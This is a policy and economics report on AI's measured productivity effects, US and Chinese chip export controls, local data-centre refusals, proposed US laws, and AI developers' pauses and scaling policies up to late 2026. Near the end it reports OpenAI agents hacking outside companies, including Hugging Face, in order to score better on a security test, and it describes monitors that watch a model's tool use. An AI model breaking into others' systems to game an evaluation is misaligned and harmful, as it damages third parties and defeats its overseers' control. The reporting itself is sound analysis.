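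They also found that the gains came from few industries. When they ranked industries from the smallest contribution to the largest, the running total of their contributions stayed below zero until they had included 64% of the economy, so all of the net growth came from the other 36%. In the 1920s, by contrast, growth sped up in nearly every branch of manufacturing. The recent narrow pickup could still broaden, but it does not yet look like the effect of a technology that is changing work everywhere.

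The strongest result in favour of AI comes from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates US GDP. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) compares industries in the quarter of sectors that used AI most in 2022 with all other industries, before and after the end of 2021. It measures AI's effect by how much more the first group sped up than the second.

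| Average growth a year | AI-intensive industries | Other industries |
|---|---|---|
| Total factor productivity, 1998–2021 | 0.75% | 0.47% |
| Total factor productivity, 2022–23 | 2.01% | −0.41% |
| Output per hour, 1998–2021 | 2.91% | 1.24% |
| Output per hour, 2022–23 | 2.99% | 0.02% |

Annual growth in total factor productivity rose by 1.26 percentage points in the AI-intensive industries and fell by 0.88 points in the others, which gives an estimated effect of about 2.1 points a year. The estimate for output per hour is 1.3 points, but almost all of it comes from a slowdown in the other industries, because output per hour in the AI-intensive ones grew about as fast as before. AI is unlikely to have caused a slowdown in industries that barely used it, and restaurants, hotels and airlines were still returning to normal after the pandemic in 2022 and 2023.

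The estimate is also too large to be plausible. A sector counted as AI-intensive with only about 7% of its companies using AI. Even if those companies produced a fifth of the sector's output, their productivity would have had to grow about ten points a year faster than other companies' to produce the estimated effect. The result also depends on how AI-intensive sectors are defined. When Highfill and Samuels chose them by their AI use in 2018 instead of 2022, finance replaced education on the list of five, and the estimated effect on total factor productivity fell to 0.9 points, which could easily be chance. They call the work preliminary, and their data end in 2023, before agents.

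Later data have not settled the matter. Luck tried six measures of industries' exposure to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Claude, and none predicted which industries' productivity growth sped up by 2024. Soto, Thieu and Allen divided industries into three groups by exposure in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note from July 2026. Productivity grew fastest in the most exposed group, but the differences between the groups had been much the same for years.

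### Building AI and using it

Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever uses the AI inside. GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government purchases and exports, minus imports. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre in Ohio, including $6 billion on imported servers and chips, investment rises by $10 billion and imports by $6 billion, so GDP rises by $4 billion. The imported equipment counts as output of the country that made it.

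According to JRJ's summary, Carollo and colleagues estimate that about half of the spending goes on imports. They also found that companies planned more than $1 trillion of new data centre projects in 2025, up from almost $300 billion in 2024. They expect the spending to pass 2% of GDP by the end of 2027. Soto and colleagues show that its contribution to growth varies from quarter to quarter, because in some quarters a surge in computer imports offsets most of the investment.

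Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, put the total gain from AI so far at about 0.3% of GDP in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), or about 0.6% including extra spending by people whose shares have risen. These are one-time additions to the level of GDP, so data-centre construction would add nothing further to growth if companies spent the same amount every year. Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

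Construction also does little to raise output per hour, because it adds hours worked by electricians, engineers and truck drivers as well as output. Even if the 0.3% had required no extra hours, it would account for only a small part of the 2.8% that output per hour has gained beyond what its old growth rate would have produced. The building boom therefore explains strong GDP growth in 2025 and 2026 better than it explains the faster productivity growth since 2022.

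Suppose a law firm pays $10,000 for a useless AI service. The software company's output rises by $10,000, and the law firm's contribution to GDP, which is its revenue minus what it buys from other firms, falls by the same amount. GDP is unchanged, but productivity appears to have risen in software and fallen in law. If the service instead lets the firm take on $30,000 more work with the same staff, GDP rises by $30,000. Comparing industries can therefore mix up making AI with benefiting from it, and Highfill and Samuels did not try to separate the two.

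*Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'* (Schneider, 2026) reports that Philip Jefferson, the Federal Reserve's vice chair, saw the AI construction boom already raising demand and prices and expected any productivity gains to come later. In June 2026, Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, said that productivity had surged earlier than in past technology booms but that the surge was hard to link to AI investment. Companies told her that "they haven't seen the productivity yet", according to Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026).

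### Other countries

Companies around the world can buy the same models, so if AI had caused most of the American pickup, other rich countries should have seen at least some of it. They had not by mid-2024. According to the European Central Bank, output per hour rose by about 1% in the euro area between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2024, and by almost 7% in the United States. In November 2025, Britain's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, cut its estimate of long-run productivity growth from 1.3% to 1.0% a year. A few months later, its American counterpart raised its own forecast because of AI.

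American firms do use more AI, but the survey by Yotzov and colleagues found a modest gap. Europe also had its own problems, above all the jump in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine, so some of the difference in productivity growth has nothing to do with technology. The comparison is good evidence that something particular to the United States drove its pickup in productivity growth up to 2024, but much weaker evidence about the two years since.

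### What an AI effect would look like

The larger AI's effect on productivity growth, the sooner it could be detected in national figures. If growth in a typical year differs from its long-run average by about one percentage point, average growth over *n* years differs from it by about 1/√*n* points, and a change has to be about twice that size to be distinguishable from ordinary variation.

| Extra productivity growth from AI each year | Years before the national figure would show it |
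|---|---|
| 0.5 points | about 16 |
| 1 point | about 4 |
| 2 points | about 1 |

The growth in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario would show up in national statistics almost at once, but Acemoglu's forecast of about 0.07 points a year would be undetectable for centuries. Industry data are better for detecting effects between the two. If AI added half a point to national growth and all of it came from industries that produce a third of output, those industries would speed up by about 1.5 points relative to the rest. Soto and colleagues suggest watching for that widening gap. It has to be wider than before 2022 to suggest an AI effect, because the most exposed industries were already growing faster.

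The most convincing evidence of AI's effect would be faster productivity growth in industries that use AI without selling it, such as law, insurance and accounting. The speedup should last even if hiring recovers and companies stop increasing their spending on data centres. If productivity growth falls back towards 1.5% as hiring recovers, Luck was probably right about surplus workers. If it falls back when data-centre spending stops rising, construction mattered more than Furman's figure suggests. Denmark would be a useful check because many workplaces there already encourage chatbot use and the country has no comparable building boom. A rise in Danish output per hour, largest in the occupations that use AI most, would be hard to attribute to any of the other explanations for the American speedup.

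The US national accounts have no separate entry for AI. Highfill and Samuels recall that economists took about 13 years after Solow's 1987 remark about computers to agree on how much computers had contributed to growth. That agreement came partly because the BEA changed how it measured the economy, for instance by counting software as investment from 1999. Highfill and Samuels want the Census Bureau to ask the same questions about AI every year, with finer industry detail, and to address the problem of companies that do not know whether they use it. Their share rose from 7% in 2018 to 25% in the 2022 data.

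## Government limits on chips, data centres and models, 2022 to 2026

Governments began limiting AI before anyone could measure what it adds to national output. Since 2022 the United States has restricted the chips that China can buy, which limits a rival's access to AI. Governments can also limit AI at home, as when a town refuses a data centre or a legislature bans a kind of model. The argument that competition makes it too risky to hold back applies mostly to limits at home, because they give up some of AI's benefits and may leave rivals with an advantage. Denying chips to a rival is a way of competing, and its main direct cost is the sales that the country's own chipmakers lose.

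### The first limits on chips for China

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department stopped most exports of advanced AI chips to China. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), issued by the department's export-licensing agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, created one new category for high-performance chips and another for computers that contain them. Exporters needed a licence to send either product to China, and officials reviewed most applications with a "presumption of denial", which meant refusing them unless the exporter made an unusually good case. The rule also covered the machines that make advanced chips, Americans who help Chinese factories make advanced chips, and some chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Without the last provision, a Chinese company could have ordered similar chips from a factory in Taiwan.

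The bureau said it wanted to keep the chips out of nuclear weapons design, military planning and the surveillance of Chinese citizens. It also argued that China's policy of combining civilian and military research makes it hard to tell whether goods will be put to civilian or military use. The controls therefore affect Chinese banks and hospitals as well as the army.

Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, responded with versions that stayed under the limit by exchanging data with each other more slowly. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its widely noticed V3 model on 2,048 of them. In October 2023 the Commerce Department switched to a measure called total processing performance, which covered these chips too. It is roughly the number of calculations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. Nvidia's H100 does about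 990 trillion 16-bit calculations a second, so it scores about 990 × 16, or 15,800.

### Quotas for most of the world

In its last full week in office, the Biden administration extended the limits to most countries. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the rule, which sorted buyers by how much the US government trusted them.

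| Buyer | Limit on advanced chips |
|---|---|
| 18 close allies | None |
| Anyone in the middle group of countries placing an order of up to about 1,700 chips | No licence needed, and the order does not count towards the country's quota |
| Other buyers in the middle group | 50,000 chips per country, or 100,000 if its government signs a security agreement with the United States |
| Approved company from the middle group | Up to 320,000 over two years |
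| Approved company from a close ally | Up to 7% of its worldwide AI computing capacity in any one country of the middle group |
| China, Russia and 21 others | Almost none |

The middle group included India, Poland and Switzerland. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, each country's quota was 790 million units of total processing performance, or 50,000 chips at about 15,800 units each. That is small by industry standards. In *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimate that OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, was running 100,000 newer and faster chips by December 2025.

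But chips bought by approved companies did not count against their country's quota. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* gives the example of a company that buys chips under an ordinary licence, so that they count against the quota of the country where it installs them. Once the company is approved, it gets its own allowance and stops drawing on the country's. The limit on a country's computing power would therefore have depended largely on whether its companies met American security standards.

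The rule was also the first US export control on the trained parameters of AI models, as Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* points out. It applied only to the most advanced models whose developers keep the parameters secret.

The Trump administration dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. Officials said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have "stifled American innovation" by burdening companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Industry and American allies had protested, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

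Competition probably influenced the decision. A country that cannot buy enough chips from Nvidia has a reason to try the rival Ascend chips made by the Chinese company Huawei. On the day of the decision, the bureau also warned companies about the risks of using Ascend chips. Two months later, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete packages of American chips, models and applications, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025). The Commerce Department later denied any plan to revive the quotas, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. Because the quotas never took effect, their withdrawal is some evidence of how unpopular it is to ration friendly customers, but not of whether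 the quotas would have worked.

### Two governments limit the same chips

Trump also reopened sales to China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and for comparable or weaker chips. To qualify, an exporter must certify that:

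- American customers will not have to wait longer for their own orders
- production for China will not take factory capacity away from chips for American users
- total shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of what American customers have received
- the Chinese buyer screens anyone who uses the chips remotely
- an independent American laboratory has tested the chips

If Nvidia had shipped 800,000 H200s to American customers, for example, it could send at most 400,000 to China. When chips are scarce, the first two conditions give American customers priority. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler had pressed staff to approve the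 sales faster.

The Chinese government then limited imports of the same chips, and by August it was licensing them case by case. American licences were understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, and several large internet companies had each received about 10,000, AsiaOne reported in *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping them. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive at the time, did not explain why.

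Chinese companies wanted these chips, so Beijing was accepting less AI now than its companies would have paid for. That contradicts the claim that no country will limit its own supply while a rival advances. However, Beijing wanted to reduce dependence on American technology and build up Chinese chipmakers, so the policy looks more like an investment in a later advantage than restraint for the world's benefit. The 600,000 chips also weaken Kessler's case for selling, since Chinese firms can hardly become loyal to American technology that their government will not let them have.

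### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them, by renting time on computers abroad. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, calls this a loophole and reports that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, is suspected of selling such access. *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that House Democrats have asked for records of how officials handled an investigation there.

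The stated purpose of the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is to stop companies getting around the export limits through data centres in third countries (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster, a supplier anywhere in the world needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries, or to their subsidiaries. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by splitting a large Chinese customer's work between them. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February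 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except to buyers headquartered in the United States. All five had been in the middle group of the January 2025 rule, most of which the new rule formally repealed. Washington abandoned worldwide quotas but again limited some of the same countries, this time because chips or computing power might pass through them to China. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reported that the rule, together with a clampdown by American AI companies, threatened methods Chinese developers had long relied on.

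### What the chip limits have achieved

China has far less computing power for AI than the United States. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under President Biden, reports in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that American firms control about 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms about 10%. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

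The export controls probably explain much of this gap, because they cover both the chips and the machines that China needs to make its own. Epoch AI notes that China has plenty of energy but that Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip bans, not money. But American companies would have built more anyway, since the largest are spending an estimated $670 billion on AI computing this year, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The gap also includes chips waiting in Hong Kong, which Beijing itself is holding back.

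The gap between the best American and Chinese models is much smaller. Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that it shrank from more than a year to two or three months while Washington was tightening the controls. Other estimates are somewhat longer, but the best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the leading American models by months.

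That is less than the difference in computing power would suggest. Suppose a Chinese developer has a seventh of an American rival's computing power. If the cost of reaching a given ability halves every eight months, as Baily and colleagues found for models of a given size, the Chinese developer would need 2.8 halvings, or about 22 months, before it could train what its rival can train today. Getting more chips would shorten the wait. Chinese developers must be making up most of the rest in other ways, such as using better methods, learning from American models, renting chips abroad and smuggling.

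Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the number that reached China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That middle figure is nearly three times the quota that the 2025 rule would have given India. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believed smuggling was happening, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*.

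Chip limits probably reduce how much AI China can use more than they reduce the quality of its best model. A developer trains a model once, but every answer the model generates takes more computing power. Chinese developers can ease this problem abroad by releasing open-weight models, since foreign customers then run them on their own chips, many of which are American. Inside China the shortage remains, although DeepSeek says Huawei's newest chips already handle a substantial share of the traffic for one of its models. Graylin thinks the controls have sped up this switch to Chinese chips. They may have, but Beijing's refusal of the H200 suggests it would now pursue the switch whatever Washington did.

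These limits have lasted because very few companies can make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them, and all of them depend on American technology or allied governments. Models are much harder to withhold, because no government can take back a model's parameters once a developer has published them.

### Refusing data centres

Domestic limits on data centres often start with local residents. In August 2025 Tucson's city council voted unanimously against annexing the site of a data centre called Project Blue, which would have used city water. The developer kept the site, which remained outside the city, and switched to a design that needed far less water. Singapore paused new data centres from 2019 to 2022 because they used so much electricity, and many companies built across the border in the Malaysian state of Johor instead. Ireland's grid operator stopped accepting most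 new data centres around Dublin after 2021. Data centres now use more than a fifth of the country's metered electricity.

A refusal delays the developer, and delay is expensive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the lifetime value of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries and found that delay affected that value more than any other factor they tested.

| Change for a US data centre worth about $10 billion over its life | Loss |
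|---|---|
| One-year delay | $550 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, with buyers paying 60% of it | $172 million |

One paper ranks the United States second to the United Arab Emirates as a place to build data centres, but a one-year delay would drop it to fifth, behind Finland, Canada and India as well. The paper warns that if democracies build too slowly, authoritarian governments will shape how the world uses AI, but in its model a year's delay reduces the value of a site by only about 5.5%. The model leaves out any advantage an AI developer might gain from having the chips a year earlier, which could matter more.

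This argument carries little weight with a town council. People in Tucson can use the same AI wherever the computers are, but only those near a data centre live with its noise and its effects on water and power. A town that refuses a data centre gives up tax revenue, and another town usually takes the project. Competition therefore does not stop a single community from refusing, and one refusal hardly affects national capacity, though many together could. In the November 2026 elections, candidates of both parties campaigned on electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, as the law firm WilmerHale described in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*.

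### National bills and the race with China

No federal law in the United States yet limits how capable an AI model may be. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the most far-reaching limit, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. It would ban AI far more capable than people, ban systems with traits the bill treats as precursors, and pause advanced AI development. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026) that the bill would cover existing systems. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the Congress that meets in January 2027.

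Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to others. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law.

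A national law would solve part of the problem by binding every American developer at once, but it would not bind Chinese developers, as opponents of regulation often point out. Trump's AI action plan of July 2025 was titled "Winning the AI Race", and in December 2025 he signed an order against state AI laws on the grounds that the country was in a race with its adversaries. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Financial Times in November 2025 that "China is going to win the AI race", and blamed Western regulation and energy costs. Nvidia profits from both lighter regulation and freer exports, so his warning is weak evidence on its own.

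Kahl argues that countries are competing in several AI races rather than one, over the best models, computing power, robots, factories and whose technology the rest of the world adopts. A lead in one does not automatically bring a lead in another. He expects the United States to stay ahead in the most advanced services while China spreads cheaper models and puts AI into machines, with neither winning outright. This weakens the claim that a country could lose everything through any delay. But Kahl is not arguing for slowing down, since he wants the United States to keep competing and considers selling advanced chips to China dangerous.

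Graylin goes further and thinks sensible safety rules would not slow the United States at all. He points out that China regulates its AI industry heavily and that America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. He also rejects the prisoner's dilemma in favour of the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. In his version, the United States is chasing the stag, superintelligence, by itself. The comparison fails because one country might well build superintelligence without the other's help.

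If American developers were six months ahead of Chinese developers and a law halved the Americans' speed while the Chinese kept theirs, the lead would shrink by half a month every month and last a year. With Graylin's estimate of a two- or three-month lead, it would last four to six months. Chinese developers would probably slow down somewhat too, since they learn from American models, so the lead would last longer. Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that withholding chips from China would give democracies a lead that they could use to build AI more carefully. On this view, limits on a rival give a government time to limit its own companies without losing the lead, but only help if it eventually uses that time to do so.

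### How China limits AI at home

In some respects, China has restricted AI at home more than the United States has. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to keep its output in line with "core socialist values". Services that could sway public opinion must also pass a government security assessment. During the national university entrance exams in June 2025, several Chinese companies switched off features that answer questions from photographs. The leading companies all did this, so none lost customers to the others. Graylin adds that the government reviews Chinese models before their public release.

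These rules apply mainly to what the public can see. The 2023 rules exempt companies and laboratories that use AI without offering it to the public, so a factory can automate inspections or a bank can automate paperwork without passing the assessment. The rules leave most uses that raise output alone and limit those that might threaten political control.

Beijing's pressure to use Chinese chips has hurt Chinese developers more. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had postponed a new model after officials encouraged it to train on Huawei's chips and the attempt failed. China is therefore willing to accept delays in AI for control or self-sufficiency. This does not show that it would accept them for safety, and American opponents of domestic limits could fairly ask for evidence that it would.

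### Why some countries could give up nuclear power

Austria, Italy and Germany gave up an important technology, nuclear power, and remained rich, while other countries went on building it. Austrians voted in 1978 not to open a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl accident, and Italy's last reactors closed in 1990. Germany shut its last three in April 2023. France came to rely on nuclear power for about two-thirds of its electricity, and China went from three reactors in 2000 to more than 55.

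They could do this mainly because nuclear power has good substitutes. A machine runs just as well on electricity from coal, gas or wind. Italy could also import electricity, some of it from French reactors, so it could still use nuclear electricity after it stopped building reactors. New reactors in Western countries tended to get more expensive over time, so a country that stopped building them did not fall further behind each year. None of the three relied on its own reactors for defence.

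The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in a 2019 working paper that Germany's retreat from nuclear power was costing it about $12 billion a year, or about 0.3% of GDP. They attributed most of that cost to about 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution, caused by the coal plants that replaced the reactors.

AI's contribution is still about that size, at 0.25% to 0.4% for the United States by Korinek and colleagues' estimate, so a country that gave it up now would lose roughly as much, relative to its economy, as Germany did. By 2030 the loss would be 1.6% of GDP in their modest scenario and 32% in their extreme one, or about five and a hundred times as much. These figures leave out any harm from AI that the country would avoid, whereas the German figure includes deaths. Whether a country could bear the loss from holding back therefore depends heavily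 on which growth forecast is right. If AI does little for growth, the argument that competition forces its use is also much weaker.

The comparison also suggests that some limits do much less economic harm than others. A country that bans large data centres but lets its firms buy AI from abroad is in Italy's position. It depends on its suppliers, though, and the chip controls show that a supplier's government may cut off sales. A country that bans the use of AI in its own offices cannot make up for the ban with imports. The United States would also find it harder to import the most advanced AI, since its own companies make it.

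AI may also become more like nuclear weapons than nuclear power. South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. Rich countries could do without reactors because they could buy electricity from others, but a country can't buy security from its rivals.

### Spreading a technology or inventing it first

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, of George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain more from spreading a general-purpose technology through their economies than from inventing it first. He thinks decades of adoption across ordinary industries matter more than the profits a country earns while it dominates a new industry, which many accounts of rising powers emphasise. Adoption, he argues, depends on having many competent engineers, not just a few brilliant ones. Germany led the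 world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States pulled ahead, in Ding's account, because it trained large numbers of mechanical engineers who carried machine-making methods from one industry to another. Japan led in consumer electronics and parts of the chip industry in the 1980s, yet American businesses adopted computers more widely.

If Ding is right, a country could slow the development of its most advanced models and lose only a modest amount of long-run growth, provided that its hospitals, factories and law firms kept adopting existing models. Limits on using AI would reduce growth much more. Chip controls would hurt China mostly by leaving its firms with too little computing power to use AI widely, and much less by making it second to develop a new model.

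Ding and Graylin agree that adoption matters most but disagree about which country is better at it. Ding has argued that China is much better at inventing technologies than at spreading them. Graylin thinks China is pulling ahead in adoption, citing its 54% share of the world's new industrial robots and the more than 100 million daily users of ByteDance's Doubao chatbot. These figures don't settle the question, because robots are an older technology that China adopted through its huge manufacturing sector, and a chatbot's popularity doesn't show how much work firms have handed to AI.

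Ding's evidence comes from technologies, such as electricity, that took decades to spread and did not improve themselves, so rivals that started second had plenty of time to catch up. If AI systems take over AI research, a lead of a few months could grow instead of shrinking, and a rival might never have time to catch up. Casar's narrower ban would apply to this kind of AI. It would leave most uses of AI alone, but competing governments would find it the hardest limit to accept.

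## AI developers that delayed or restricted models, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 thousands of people asked AI developers to hold back their models voluntarily, and none announced that it would. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or postponed some of their training for safety reasons. Most of these delays lasted weeks, and both companies kept selling the models they had already released.

### The pause that nobody took

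On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The institute, a non-profit that works on dangers from new technology, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify, and asked governments to step in if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company that July.

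No developer announced a pause in response to the March 2023 open letter, which asked AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Sam Altman said in April that the letter lacked technical detail and that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, which it released in December. No company had released a model clearly better than GPT-4 when the six months ended, but that was because such models take a long time to build, so the lack of releases is not evidence that the letter worked.

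Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the idea of a pause "made little sense back then", because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about how dangerous AI behaves. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a fair point about laboratory research, but people could have started building tools to slow everyone down at once in 2023, whatever the models could do. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* were still asking for such tools in July 2026.

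### Promises to stop, and what they say about rivals

Several developers kept building models but published conditions under which they would stop. Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. These policies name a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and list the safeguards a company must have in place before it trains or releases a model with that ability. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves.

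The companies have since rewritten these promises, and the later versions depend more on what competitors do.

| Document | When the company will stop | If a rival goes ahead without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | It pauses training if its safeguards are not ready | It loosens the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe, and after consulting governments |
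| Anthropic, October 2024 | The same | It may lower its safeguards if it admits how high the overall risk is and presses the US government to regulate |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | It delays if the risk of catastrophe is significant and it has a clear lead | The promise to delay lapses when the lead does |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | It does not release models above "medium" risk or develop models above "high" risk any further | No specific rule |
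| OpenAI, April 2025 | It does not release "High" models without sufficient safeguards, and needs them for "Critical" models even during development | It may lower its safeguards if it says so publicly and the overall risk does not rise meaningfully |

Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed for a "substantial loosening of these restrictions" only if someone else's recklessness threatened the world. Under the 2024 version, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections, reasoning that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. In the 2026 version, Anthropic explained the change by arguing that if careful companies stopped and others did not, the "developers with the weakest protections would set the pace."

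OpenAI's position moved the same way. The 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for Critical models "irrespective of deployment plans", so the company cannot avoid the rule by keeping a model internal. But it also lets OpenAI relax its requirements after a rival's risky release, as long as its safeguards stay "more protective than the other AI developer". If every company had this clause and used it, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful company. That company would then have no reason to improve, and the others would have little room to relax their safeguards further.

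Developers cannot relax some duties in this way because the law imposes them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers models that fall under the European Union's AI Act, which applies equally to any rival that sells in the EU.

The promises caused few delays before 2026. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new Claude Opus 4 would help people make biological or chemical weapons, but it had the required safeguards ready and released the model with them. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the filters against such weapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. In 2026, after weakening their promises, both companies stopped some of their work because their models had become more dangerous.

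### What companies held back

The table describes seven cases in the same terms. The first is a model that Anthropic finished in 2022, which is included because the results appeared in 2023.

| Model | What the company withheld | For how long | Cost to the company | What rivals did meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude (Anthropic) | Release | About seven months, to March 2023 | The chance to launch the first popular chatbot | OpenAI launched ChatGPT |
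| Voice Engine (OpenAI) | General release | More than a year from March 2024 | Probably small | ElevenLabs went on selling voice cloning |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | The model's parameters | About three weeks in 2025 | Probably small | Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | General release | No planned end when announced in April 2026 | Sales to everyone outside a small group | OpenAI opened a similar tool to vetted users |
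| Astra (OpenAI) | Part of its training and testing | Two weeks in summer 2026, longer for some work | Delayed research and extra computing | Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | Release | For good, with a successor in November 2026 | One missed launch | Google released several models |
| Next Claude (Anthropic) | Start of training | At least six weeks, from November 2026 | Time, and the work of over 100 technical staff | OpenAI called for shared limits |

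Anthropic held back the first Claude partly to run more safety tests and partly to avoid starting a race, but ChatGPT's release started one anyway. The New York Times reported in February 2023 that OpenAI's executives had rushed ChatGPT out because they feared a rival would release a chatbot first. Anthropic's restraint therefore did not reassure OpenAI, which could not know how long a rival would wait.

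Two early OpenAI cases show that one company's caution can achieve little when others offer the same thing. Voice Engine could copy a person's voice from a 15-second recording, and OpenAI limited it to a few partners because of the risk of fraud. But other companies already sold voice cloning, and in January 2024 someone had used it to fake President Biden's voice in calls to New Hampshire voters. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K2 the same day OpenAI postponed gpt-oss for more safety tests.

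In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, to about fifty organisations that maintain or defend important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. Even a short restriction was useful, because the organisations needed only a head start. OpenAI's cybersecurity action plan assumes that such an advantage will be short, since "techniques spread, competitors adapt, research gaps narrow". In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its own new model, Astra, had reached the Critical level, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

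### OpenAI's stops between August and November 2026

In 2026, OpenAI paused Astra work that did not meet its new security rules. It was also responding to a security breach that summer, in which a swarm of its AI agents, trying to score better on a security test, broke into the systems of outside companies, including Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this type of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. The largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August.

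According to the same post, automated monitors now watch Astra whenever it uses tools, and they take roughly 20% as much computing power as the work they watch. A company that devotes a fixed number of chips to monitored work can therefore do about 17% less of it (1 − 1/1.2) than a rival using the same chips without monitors.

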